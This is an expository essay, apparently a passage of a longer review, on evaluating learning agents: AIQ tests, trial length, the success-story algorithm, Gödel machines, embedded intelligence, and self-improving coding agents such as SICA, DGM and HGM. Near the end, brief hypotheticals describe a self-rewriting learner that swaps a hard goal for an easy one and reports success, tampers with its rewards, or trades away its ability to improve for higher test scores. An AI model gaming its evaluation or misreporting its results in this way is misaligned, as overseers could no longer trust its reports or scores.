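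Many of the programs were fairly complex. Over 60% were longer than 10 symbols, and Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols.

Reversing the rewards makes random play score zero on average. Suppose a program gives 100 points for four of the five possible actions and takes away 100 for the fifth. A learner that acts at random averages 60 points in this environment and -60 in the reversed one, so the two cancel out. A learner that works out the rule can get 100 in both, by avoiding the fifth action in the original environment and always choosing it in the reversed one.

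### More accuracy from the same number of trials

A score based on randomly drawn programs varies from one sample to the next, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of programs. Legg and Veness usually ran 10,000 samples per test. They ran the test on many processor cores at once and used several techniques to get more accuracy from the same amount of computation.

One technique is stratified sampling, which sorts the possible programs into groups by features such as length, runs more trials in groups where a learner's results vary a lot, and weights each group by its true probability. In a test of a version of Q-learning, this cut the share of trials spent on programs of 10 symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. The technique made the test roughly four times as efficient.

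They also run competing learners on the same programs, so that none wins by getting an easier sample. If each learner's score has a variance of 1 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.2. This is especially useful in a search for better programs, which involves repeatedly testing whether a modified learner is better than the old version.

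Finally, they run each program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed ones. A learner that scores well by luck in the first run will often score badly in the second, so the average of the two is more stable. For learners other than the random one, this typically improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

All these techniques reduce the error that comes from using a limited number of programs. They do nothing about the limited number of cycles.

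### Why AIQ doesn't discount late rewards

Universal intelligence limits each environment's total reward to 1, but a tester who draws environment programs at random cannot know whether they will stay within this limit. Geometric discounting avoids this problem by keeping the total finite whatever the program does. The tester can then end the trial when the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

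Legg and Veness decided against discounting for their main tests because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when a learner has probably learned the most. With a discount rate γ of 0.999, all the cycles after cycle 10,000 together get less than 0.005% of the weight. In a trial of 100,000 cycles that counts every cycle equally, they get 90%.

A larger γ moves the weight to later cycles but requires a longer trial. Putting half the weight on the cycles after 50,000 requires a γ of about 0.999986, and the last 1% of the weight then lies beyond cycle 330,000. An equally weighted trial of 100,000 cycles also puts half the weight after cycle 50,000, so it uses computing time much more efficiently.

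Weighting rewards equally brings back the hard cut-off that universal intelligence had avoided. A reward in cycle 100,000 counts as much as one in cycle 1, but a reward in cycle 100,001 doesn't count at all. Legg and Veness therefore repeated their tests with different trial lengths.

### The learner that needed long trials

They compared six learners, in trials that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 cycles:

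- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq keeps track of each action's average reward and ignores the observations. It usually chooses the best action so far, but sometimes tries a random one.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning.
- Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning that also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward.
- HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a runnable approximation of AIXI. It builds a model of the environment from the recent history and plans by simulating possible futures.

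Legg and Veness tuned the settings of every learner except Random. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the learners finished in the order of the list, with MC-AIXI first, as the researchers had expected. In shorter trials, every score was lower except Random's, which stayed at zero. MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the other learners kept their order. Legg and Veness suggested that MC-AIXI's complex model of the world is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful.

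This reversal is like the one between A and B, but it happened in randomly generated environments that weren't designed to produce it. A search that used only short trials would have dropped MC-AIXI, the learner that performed best at 100,000 cycles, but it would have ranked the remaining learners correctly. Those learners are much more like each other than like MC-AIXI. Three are forms of Q-learning, and Freq also chooses actions by their estimated rewards, while only MC-AIXI builds a model and plans with it.

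Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to score equally well in short trials, but their initial attempts failed. They also tried discounting, and the results were similar to those of shorter trials without discounting, as one would expect if discounting mostly removes the late cycles from the score.

Legg and Veness say that tests longer than 100,000 cycles may be needed to find out whether some of the more complicated learners have reached their highest possible AIQ. The ranking at 100,000 cycles, their longest trial, may therefore not be final, and MC-AIXI's lead might have kept growing.

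Trial length also affects decisions about a single learner's design. In trials of 50,000 cycles, Legg and Veness gave MC-AIXI more simulations for each decision, and its score rose consistently. They also increased its context depth, which sets the maximum size of the model it can learn. The score seemed to level off at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too large to be sure. They thought deeper models might help only in longer trials.

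### Reproducing the results

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with newly drawn programs. Legg and Veness had given few details of their results, so anyone who wanted to improve the test needed precise figures for comparison. The table shows how far his best scores for two of the learners differed from the original ones:

| Trial length | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
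|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | -0.5 ± 0.6 | +3.5 ± 1.8 |
| 3,000 | -0.3 ± 0.7 | +2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | -0.9 ± 0.6 | -0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | -1.4 ± 0.7 | -1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | -1.1 ± 0.7 | -4.3 ± 1.8 |

Freq and the other forms of Q-learning also scored within 1.5 points of their original results. MC-AIXI scored higher than before in short trials and lower in long ones, so its improvement from 1,000 to 100,000 cycles was almost 8 points smaller. The ranking of the learners by highest score stayed the same. Vadinský couldn't fully explain the differences because he didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI.

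He then tested 840 combinations of MC-AIXI's settings at all five trial lengths. Whether a trial lasted 1,000 cycles or longer explained 36.5% of the variation in scores, twice as much as the most important of MC-AIXI's own settings, the number of steps it plans ahead. Scores averaged 35.1 in the 1,000-cycle trials and 45.6 in the longer ones.

Some settings looked worse in short trials than in long ones. MC-AIXI takes some random actions to explore, and in most combinations of settings it explores less over time. In trials of 1,000 cycles, combinations whose exploration decreased very slowly or not at all averaged 30.6, against 36.9 for the rest. In longer trials, only those whose exploration never decreased stood out as worse. Slowly decreasing exploration would therefore have looked like a disadvantage in a 1,000-cycle test, although longer trials showed no sign of a similar disadvantage.

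Doubling the trial length from 50,000 to 100,000 cycles was not enough to give deeper models an advantage. Among the best group of settings in the longer trials, a context depth of 8 averaged 51.9, while depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0. The deeper models might do better with even more time, or these environments may not contain enough structure to require them.

### Changing the reference machine

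Any test based on universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, and Legg and Veness tried only BF. They also ran it with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. All the learners took longer to learn when there were more actions and observations, but the results were otherwise similar. Swapping the order of the reward and the observation also made little difference. Legg and Veness found it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results, but they accepted that others would need to test more machines.

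Vadinský got a different result when he changed the number of symbols. With more actions to choose from, every learner except Freq scored lower, and their ranking changed. MC-AIXI's score fell especially far. He suggested that its settings, which he had chosen for 5 symbols, may have fitted that version of the test too closely.

Trial length is another possible explanation. If more actions make every agent learn more slowly, a trial with the same number of cycles covers less of each performance curve. The score of a slow starter such as MC-AIXI would suffer most, even with suitable settings. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to search for new settings with 20 symbols and also run longer trials.

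In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, the published version of this work, Vadinský (2018) judged AIQ to be reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between learners were small, and he suggested that the environments may not yet be complex enough. A thorough test also takes a lot of computation, because it has to search through many settings for each learner. Trying 840 combinations of settings for 100,000 cycles each takes as many cycles as trying 84,000 combinations for 1,000 each.

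### Deep reinforcement learning

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied AIQ to two neural-network learners, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both directly adjust their probabilities of choosing each action. They are "on-policy" methods, meaning they learn from the actions they currently choose, whereas Q-learning can also learn from actions it would no longer choose.

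VPG, PPO and Q-learning reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely in short trials. VPG and PPO, the on-policy learners, started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. A tester who used only short trials would have mistaken what were mainly differences in learning speed for large differences in ability. The problem was more serious in MC-AIXI's case, because the eventual winner scored lower in short trials.

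The results for VPG and PPO also depended on a setting called steps per epoch, which determines how much experience the learner collects before each update. Suppose a learner collects 4,000 steps before it first updates its network. A trial of 1,000 steps would then measure only how well the untrained network performs. A learner that updates every 100 steps would make ten updates in the same trial, and could score higher even if the first learner learns more from each step of experience.

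## How can a learner that rewrites itself be scored?

PPO, Q-learning and MC-AIXI each update themselves by a fixed procedure throughout a trial. A self-modifying learner can replace its own update procedure, so the program a tester scores at the start may not be the program that acts later. Predicting its later performance therefore requires predicting its rewrites too.

One change can also affect the value of every later change. Suppose two learners change their own code equally often. Each change by the first learner adds 5 points to its score. The second learner uses its first change to improve the code that writes the changes. This adds no points itself, but makes each later change worth 6 points. The first learner leads by 25 to 24 after five changes, they are level after six, and the second leads by 114 to 100 after 20. A test right after the first change would have shown only that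 the second learner was 5 points behind.

A tester can reset an ordinary learner and average its results over hundreds of trials, but a learner that must decide during its run whether to keep a rewrite has only that run's results to use. One early solution was to let a person decide. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

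### Keeping the changes that speed up reward

The success-story algorithm replaces the user with a rule that the learner can apply to itself. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that lives once, with a clock that never resets. Before the learner changes any part of itself, it saves the old version. From time to time, a check looks at the latest change still in force and works out the average reward per step since then. If this average is higher than the average since the surviving change before it, the latest change stays. Otherwise the algorithm restores the old version and repeats the test on the next most recent change. The earliest surviving change has to beat the average over the learner's whole life. (Changes made between two checks stand or fall together.)

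If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and the surviving changes happened at times t1, t2, ..., tk, then after every check

R(t)/t < (R(t) - R(t1))/(t - t1) < ... < (R(t) - R(tk))/(t - tk).

Suppose a learner has collected 50 points by t = 100. It changed itself at t = 40, when it had 14 points, and again at t = 80, when it had 39:

| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
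|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Change at t = 40 | 36 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Change at t = 80 | 11 | 20 | 0.55 |

The algorithm undoes the change made at t = 80. The learner has averaged 0.55 points per step since then, which is above its lifetime average of 0.50 but below the 0.60 it has averaged since the change at t = 40. It earned 25 points between steps 40 and 80, or 0.625 per step, so its rate fell after the second change. The algorithm then keeps the change made at t = 40 because 0.60 is above the lifetime average.

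The change at t = 40 is credited with all the reward since then, including any that later changes brought in. A change that only improves later changes can therefore be kept, as long as those later changes bring in enough reward before the next check. Elapsed time includes the time the learner spends computing and learning. Universal intelligence does not count thinking time, but here a change that leads to slightly better actions after much longer calculations will probably fail the check.

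A change whose benefits come late can still be lost. Suppose learner A from the earlier sections receives its current score as a reward at every step. It averages 57 points per step until t = 200, when it discards everything it has learned and starts again with B's learning rule. Its score drops to zero and takes about 110 steps to get back to 60, and the average since the change doesn't pass 57 until about t = 450. Any check before that undoes the change, and the learner goes back to a plateau of 60 when it could have reached 90. The algorithm uses only the average since the change, so it ignores the fact that rewards were rising. If the new rule could build on what A already knew, the score would climb from 60 straight away and the change would survive.

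The timing of the checks therefore matters in the same way as trial length. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that there is no good way to set the timing in advance when the delay before a reward is unknown. In one of their designs, the learner can postpone the next check until a certain number of further rewards have arrived, and it can learn how long to wait. But learning to wait changes the learner, and that change has to pass the same checks.

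The learner also judges each change from a single experience. A useless change looks like a success if rewards happen to rise just after it, and a useful change can look like a failure if the tasks suddenly get harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that their algorithm makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does. They also don't claim that it finds the best possible behaviour or improves at any particular speed.

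One experiment tested the success-story algorithm, which undoes some of a learner's changes to itself, in a maze with up to seven goals. The learner searched for short programs that led to each goal, and after each success it became more likely to use the instructions in the winning program again. It needed 1,820,000 steps to complete all the tasks without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. With the algorithm, only 63 modifications were still in force at the end, compared with 996 without it. Each version used the learning rate that suited it best.

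Part of the benefit came from reversing changes that had helped earlier. After the learner found the fifth goal, it strongly favoured the instructions in the shortest program that led there, which made the sixth goal harder to find. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of those changes, which sped up the search for the sixth goal. A test on the fifth goal before that reversal would have given the learner high marks even though it was poorly prepared for the next task.

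In another experiment, the learner could change its own probabilities with an instruction in its own programming language, so it could also change how it changed itself. It practised on a series of functions that began with x + y and ended with (x + y - z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last one almost perfectly, whereas random search would need about 10^17 trials on average. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, about 200 survived. The learner modified itself more often early on and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. The experiment doesn't show how much undoing self-modifications contributed, because the learner, unlike random search, had first practised on easier functions.

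Ren and colleagues argue that systems like this were hard to scale up because they had to search vast spaces of low-level code. Language models narrow the search by proposing changes in ordinary language. This may make good changes easier to find, but the learner still has to work out which ones to keep.

### Replacing the trial with a proof

A learner that could prove in advance that a change was worthwhile wouldn't need to try it out. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the machine's utility, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. It writes a possible replacement for the machine's code and tries to prove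 a "target theorem" that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the present code in place. Once it finds a proof, the machine makes the switch. The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher.

The value of keeping the present code includes the gains from any rewrites it would later find. Suppose a machine has 9,000 steps left and earns 0.5 points per step. A replacement that earns 0.6 but has no proof searcher would be worth 5,400 points, more than the 4,500 the machine would earn if it never changed. But if the present code would find a rewrite after another 1,000 steps that earns 0.9, keeping it is worth 500 + 7,200 = 7,700 points, and the target theorem is false. A replacement that earned 0.6 and kept the searcher running at the same speed would be worth 7,800, so the machine could adopt it.

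For this reason, Schmidhuber says the machine is not greedy. Any rewrite that passes is the best available, given the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs. But proving the theorem could be difficult, because the machine has to establish something about what its own search would have found.

The machine can still choose a change with a delayed benefit, as long as the benefit comes within its lifetime. If A has 800 steps left when it considers starting again with B's rule, the change would yield about 63,000 points, against 48,000 for staying at the plateau. Both formulas are known, so the proof is a short calculation. A success-story check 100 steps after the change would undo it.

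The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's reward unless a background program eventually halts. If the program never halts, the rewrite is an improvement, but for some such programs the axioms can't prove that they never halt. A machine with a limited lifetime could run the program to see whether it halts in time, but this might use up the steps in which the rewrite would have increased the reward. Schmidhuber concludes that any realistic machine also can't benefit from a rewrite if the proof needs more time or memory than the machine has.

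The machine could be uncertain about its environment and still prove that a change is worthwhile. The theorem concerns expected utility given everything the machine has observed, so the machine could run an experiment and use the results in the proof. But its axioms have to state how likely different environments are and how observations should change those probabilities. Khatri and colleagues chose larger batches because long training runs gave better results with them, and they didn't have to derive the advantage from a formal description of the model and the hardware.

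Schmidhuber responds that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, humans can't do much about it either. This seems too strong, since engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements and are often right. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require a proof and relies on benchmark scores instead, which brings back the problem that a short trial may not predict long-run capability.

Proofs also don't help a tester choose between learners, because a Gödel machine's proofs compare two of its own possible futures. Two Gödel machines with the same problem solver but different axioms would behave alike until one found a proof and rewrote itself, which could take longer than any trial.

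### Scoring the program that starts it all

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define a score for the initial program that includes everything it later becomes. They first combine universal intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which judges a program by what it can do on a given computer in limited time. At each step, the program chooses an action and the program that will run next. Its value is the expected utility of this step plus the value of that next program.

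They then drop the assumption that a learner controls its own code. A real program sits in a computer that other people and programs can alter, damage or switch off. Orseau and Ring therefore put the program inside the environment, which also does all its computing. The value of a program with history h is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)].

The sum covers every form π the program might take next, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the program into that form. The utility u lies between 0 and 1. Each step has a weight γ, and the weights of all steps add up to 1.

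For example, suppose only the first ten steps count, with a weight of 0.1 each. Program P never changes and gets a utility of 0.5 at every step, so its score is 0.5. Program Q gets 0.2 at the first step and then rewrites itself. With probability 0.8, the new version gets 0.9 at each of the other nine steps. With probability 0.2, something in the environment corrupts it during the rewrite and it gets nothing more. Q's score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.67, which is higher than P's, although P would have scored higher in a one-step trial.

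The tester doesn't have to decide which later program still counts as Q. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The initial program is a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 after that, and moving patterns from outside the square may destroy it. The program might drift across the grid or merge with its surroundings until nobody could say where it ends. The score still depends only on how long the heart is likely to survive, given the initial square. Orseau and Ring limit the size of this square, which corresponds to the amount of code programmers are willing to write, but they don't limit what it grows into.

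The program's computing time is now also limited to what its environment provides. A program that computes for too long may lose its heart before it acts. A program can increase its score by acquiring a faster computer.

The score also includes improvements that people make to the program. Orseau and Ring mention that an embedded agent can predict that humans will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Taken literally, the definition allows a mediocre program that attracts a thousand volunteer programmers to outscore a better one that nobody maintains. This is sensible for deciding which program to release into the world, but as a measure of intelligence, the score mixes the program's abilities with those of its helpers.

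The choice of environment matters even more than before. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it zero reward and gives every other agent the maximum. Orseau and Ring therefore weight environments by ρ, which represents how likely each is to be the real one. But they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", since it describes the universe we live in.

As with any explicit discount, the weights determine how long a trial has to be, no matter how the program later rewrites itself. A tester who cares about performance over a million steps needs a trial of about that length, in an environment close enough to the real one. Orseau and Ring avoid proving anything about an agent that reasons about itself, because they compare the values of all possible initial programs. This comparison doesn't show how to design a program that does well, and Fallenstein and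 Soares (2014) return to self-reference in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

### Potential ability

A program that can do little today may still be able to learn a great deal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) observe in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* that people often judge animals, including other humans, by what they could become. They propose studying the same property in machines. They say that potential ability ordinarily refers to how quickly and how probably a subject will acquire an ability.

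Speed and probability are essential here because, without them, the question of whether a machine could become able to do something has a trivial answer for many machines. A universal machine can run any program it receives as input. For example, an interpreter that only runs the programs it is given can't play chess by itself, but it could if someone sent it a chess program, and it could translate if someone sent it translation software. Every universal machine has this potential to do anything a computer can do, so a measure based only on that potential would give them all the same score and couldn't rank them.

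The ranking becomes meaningful once the tester limits each machine's time and experience. Suppose a chess program is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, long. If the interpreter receives random bits, the chance that the first 8,000 spell out that program is 2^(-8000). If it receives only chess positions and game results, it will never play well, whereas a good learner might improve after a few thousand games. But if a programmer in the environment sends the right code on the first day, the interpreter becomes a strong player sooner than the learner. Potential therefore depends on which environments a machine is likely to encounter, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also point out. They examine the potential of environments too, since a subject's surroundings and education can speed up or spoil its development.

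A learner's potential can be permanent or temporary, and self-modification can destroy it. If an interpreter permanently hands control to a chess program, it becomes much better at chess but can no longer become a translator. A self-modifying learner might also delete the code it uses to change itself and fill the freed memory with stored answers. Its test scores would rise as it lost the ability to improve. This would be a disastrous trade for someone choosing a seed AI, but a test of present ability would reward it.

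### Measuring a system that changes

In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues complained that most proposed tests of intelligent systems measure them at a single point in time. This leaves out adaptation, which they regard as the central feature of a general-purpose system. They want testers to measure how fast a system learns, how well it retains and transfers what it knows, and how much new learning interferes with old.

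A basic measure is the performance P(X, A, K) of a system A with knowledge K on a task X. Knowledge includes skills and priorities as well as facts. To see how the system develops, the tester starts it with knowledge K0, lets it train until time t_n, measures its performance and repeats this for different values of t_n. This produces a performance curve for an explicitly stated starting knowledge. By varying K0, the tester can tell whether two systems differ because one learns faster or because it knew more at the start.

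A self-modifying learner is harder to separate from its knowledge. Bieger and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can be blurry, and allow K to include everything about the system's mind that can change. If a learner can rewrite all of its code, then all of it belongs to K, and almost nothing is left for A to refer to. The tester is then scoring K0, the initial program, as Orseau and Ring do.

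Another of their measures is the training time a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Learner A reaches 50 points after about 18 steps and B after about 81, so A looks better at that level. B reaches 70 points after about 150 steps, but A never does. The tester now has to choose a level instead of a trial length, and a level that is too low favors fast starters again. If the level is high, the tester may wait forever for a learner like A, without knowing whether it is about to rewrite itself.

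Bieger and colleagues also want to compare learners by averaging their results over a whole class of tasks. This requires a common scale and corrections for the size and complexity of each task. They aim to predict how much time a learner will need for a new task of the same kind. They don't expect any single test or standard set of tests to be enough, and call for a theory of tasks that testers could use to construct suitable tests. They say most of their questions still lack good answers.

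One proposed requirement is that a general AI should adapt its behaviour to new situations without changing its core values. This matters especially for programs that rewrite themselves, because a learner that could rewrite its own goals might replace a hard goal with an easy one and then report complete success. Under Orseau and Ring's definition, this wouldn't raise its score, because the utility function belongs to the tester and need not appear in the program. A Gödel machine could adopt new goals only after proving that the switch was worthwhile under its existing ones. The success-story algorithm relies on rewards from the environment, so it gives no protection if the learner finds a way to tamper with them.

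## Can a program be scored by what its descendants achieve?

Orseau and Ring's score gives an initial program credit for everything it turns into, but nobody can compute it for a real search. As a practical substitute, a search in which programs write other programs can keep a family tree and judge each program by the test results of its descendants (the programs it wrote, and the programs those wrote in turn).

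### A fitness test for fitness tests

The Seed AI blogger first used this idea to choose between tests. *A fitness test of a fitness test* (2007) says that a good test is one whose high scorers tend to write programs that score even higher. The blogger considered this property necessary and thought it might even be sufficient. If so, the best test might be the one that most often produces new Masters, which are programs that have written a new record-setter. Counting Masters over a fixed time also penalizes tests that take needlessly long.

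A worthless test that gives every program full marks automatically fails this standard, because no program can set a new record. A test that assigns random scores is harder to exclude, because programs will sometimes set records by luck. Among a million programs with random scores, about 13 beat every score before them, and scoring a million programs this way takes very little time. The blogger therefore suggested that every test might have to start with a "kernel" of real intelligence testing, such as compressing a string or predicting a sequence of numbers.

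The whole proposal depends on this kernel. Suppose a test scores programs by their length. If a program prints a copy of itself with one extra symbol, the copy scores higher and can do the same in turn. High scorers reliably write higher scorers, but the programs don't become more intelligent. A kernel that contributes only a small part of the score wouldn't prevent this.

Judging a fitness test this way is also slow, because each test needs a whole search to show what its high scorers go on to write. If each search tries 1,000 programs for a second each, comparing 1,000 fitness tests takes over 11 days. Shorter searches would bring back the original problem by favouring tests that produce records early. The blogger hoped to evolve a good test first, or to evolve the test and the solution together, but admitted that this might be just a dream.

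### Choosing parents by their own scores

Coding agents that edit their own code made it possible to run such searches with capable programs, but the early ones ignored descendants when they chose parents. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe SICA, which keeps an archive of its versions and has the best one so far write the next. An agent's score combines success on benchmark tasks with low cost and speed:

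U = 0.5 · success + 0.25 · (1 - cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 - time/300 seconds).

Neither of the last two terms can fall below zero. After 300 seconds, the system cancels the attempt and halves U.

An agent that solves a task in 290 seconds for $5 scores 0.63. One that gives up after 10 seconds, having spent 10 cents, scores 0.49. A third agent would have solved the task in 360 seconds, but the system cancels it a minute before it finishes. By then it has spent $5 and produced nothing correct, so it scores 0.06, far below the agent that gave up.

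Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit may have kept the initial scores below what the language model could achieve. They also say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and it soon wrote itself better editing tools. Part of the rise therefore came from fitting more work into five minutes.

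Early ideas also influenced later ones. Robeyns and colleagues found that after a poor first idea, such as caching open files, the agents often proposed variations of it. An agent can therefore help or harm its successors in ways that its own score doesn't capture.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gives every agent in its archive some chance of being selected as a parent, so a mediocre agent can still lead to a much better one. Zhang and colleagues select each parent at random, with a probability that rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent the search found solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search did worse when the original agent made every edit, and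 when the search always built on the latest version instead of using an archive.

But DGM gives an agent no credit for having good descendants. Each working child lowers its parent's chance of selection, however well the child performs.

### Giving credit to the whole family

*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first posted in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposes to select parents by their families. It borrows the word "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

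CMP(a) = expected value of the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in a's final clade.

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves. This formula assumes the search can identify the best agent. The general definition uses whichever agent the search would pick.

CMP depends on how many edits remain. Suppose agent X solves 50% of the tasks and agent Y solves 45%, but Y is better at editing code. With no edits left, their CMPs are 50% and 45%. With ten edits left, the expected score of the best descendant might be 55% for X and 60% for Y, so Y becomes the better parent. CMP also depends on how the search allocates its budget, because an agent that the search never picks to write a child can't have good descendants.

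Nobody knows these values during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates them from results so far. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its current descendants have taken and calculates the share they passed:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 6 of 10 | 14 of 50 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Agent Q | 4 of 10 | 26 of 50 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

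P scores higher on its own tests, but HGM ranks Q above it. Pooling also makes good use of each test, because the result counts for the agent that took it and for all its ancestors.

HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent writes the next child. For each agent, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + its family's passes and 1 + its family's failures, and the agent with the highest number is chosen. Because the draws are random, HGM doesn't always choose the family with the highest pass rate. Each distribution is centred near the family's pass rate and gets narrower as the family takes more tests. P's number will exceed Q's only about 3% of the time. A new agent with no results is equally likely to draw any number between 0 and 1, so it beats Q half the time. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows all the distributions so that it chooses the leading families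 more often.

HGM also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. In SICA and DGM, a new agent goes straight into testing and can keep using up tests even after failing nine tasks in a row. HGM assigns one task at a time, choosing the agent by a similar random draw based on each agent's own results. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

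The pooled pass rate is an average, while CMP refers to the best agent in the clade. Suppose one agent in a clade solves 60% of tasks and nine others solve 20%. If each takes 10 tests, the pooled rate is 24%. If the best agent takes 90 tests and the others still take 10 each, the pooled rate is 40%. HGM gives more tests to agents that do well, which moves the average toward the best agent's rate.

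### What Theorem 1 proves

The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Theorem 1 states that a search with access to exact CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Testers can reset every test, and neither its timing nor earlier events affect the expected result.
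- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In the proof's setting, the machine compares its current agent with that agent's newest child and chooses one as the next parent. It can't go back to the other later, so the final agent has to come from the chosen agent's line. Each option's CMP is the expected final performance if the machine chooses it, so picking the option with the higher CMP is the best decision by definition.

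Theorem 1 applies only to exact CMP values, which no one could compute without already knowing how the search would end. The theorem provides no guarantee for HGM's pooled pass rate, which uses only the descendants that exist so far. Experiments are needed to test whether that pass rate predicts later improvement.

### How well does the family score predict improvement?

After each search, the developers of HGM looked up the best pass rate that any of an agent's descendants had achieved, leaving out the agent itself. They then calculated how strongly this correlated with the score that the search had used. For SICA and DGM, this was the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM, it was the family score, but without the agent's own tests or the branch that contained its best descendant, since including that branch would have given away part of the answer. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports these correlations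 for Polyglot and for SWE-Verified-60, a set of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Search | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. HGM has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead in the unweighted results for SWE-Verified-60 is small.

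These figures are calculated from few agents. An agent needs at least two children to be included, because HGM ignores the branch with the best descendant. In a tree of 55 agents, at most 27 can have that many. With 27 independent agents, a correlation of 0.512 would have a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.75, which includes the corresponding figures for SICA and DGM. The interval for the Polyglot correlation of 0.873 would stay above 0.7. However, the agents are not independent, since an agent and its parent often have the same best descendant.

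The method description implies that each search's score was compared with later results in that search's own tree. The trees may have differed in ways that affect the correlations. For example, SICA's run on SWE-Verified-60 broke down after 360 of the planned 800 tests. A fairer comparison would calculate both kinds of score for the same agents in the same tree.

HGM's predictions may also be self-fulfilling, because HGM expands high-scoring families more often. Suppose every agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 10 tests. By luck alone, the best of 20 descendants will pass about 79% of its tests on average, and the best of 2 about 59%. If an early lucky streak leads HGM to expand one family more than another, that family will tend to have a higher best score even if its agents are no better.

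The final agents also did better with HGM. Each search had 800 tests and the same starting agent:

| Search | SWE-Verified-60 | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-Verified-60, HGM's agent solved 34 tasks and DGM's solved 32. The Polyglot percentages are also consistent with a two-task difference, 18 against 16 out of 59. Chance could easily produce differences this small, and the searches had used the same tasks to choose their agents. The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, but part of it comes from letting edits and tests run in parallel without waiting for each other, which doesn't depend on the family score.

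Running tests in parallel also made agents with few results look better than they were, because easy tasks usually finish first. Many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. The HGM paper reports that this bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but 800 tests shared among 55 agents come to only about 15 each.

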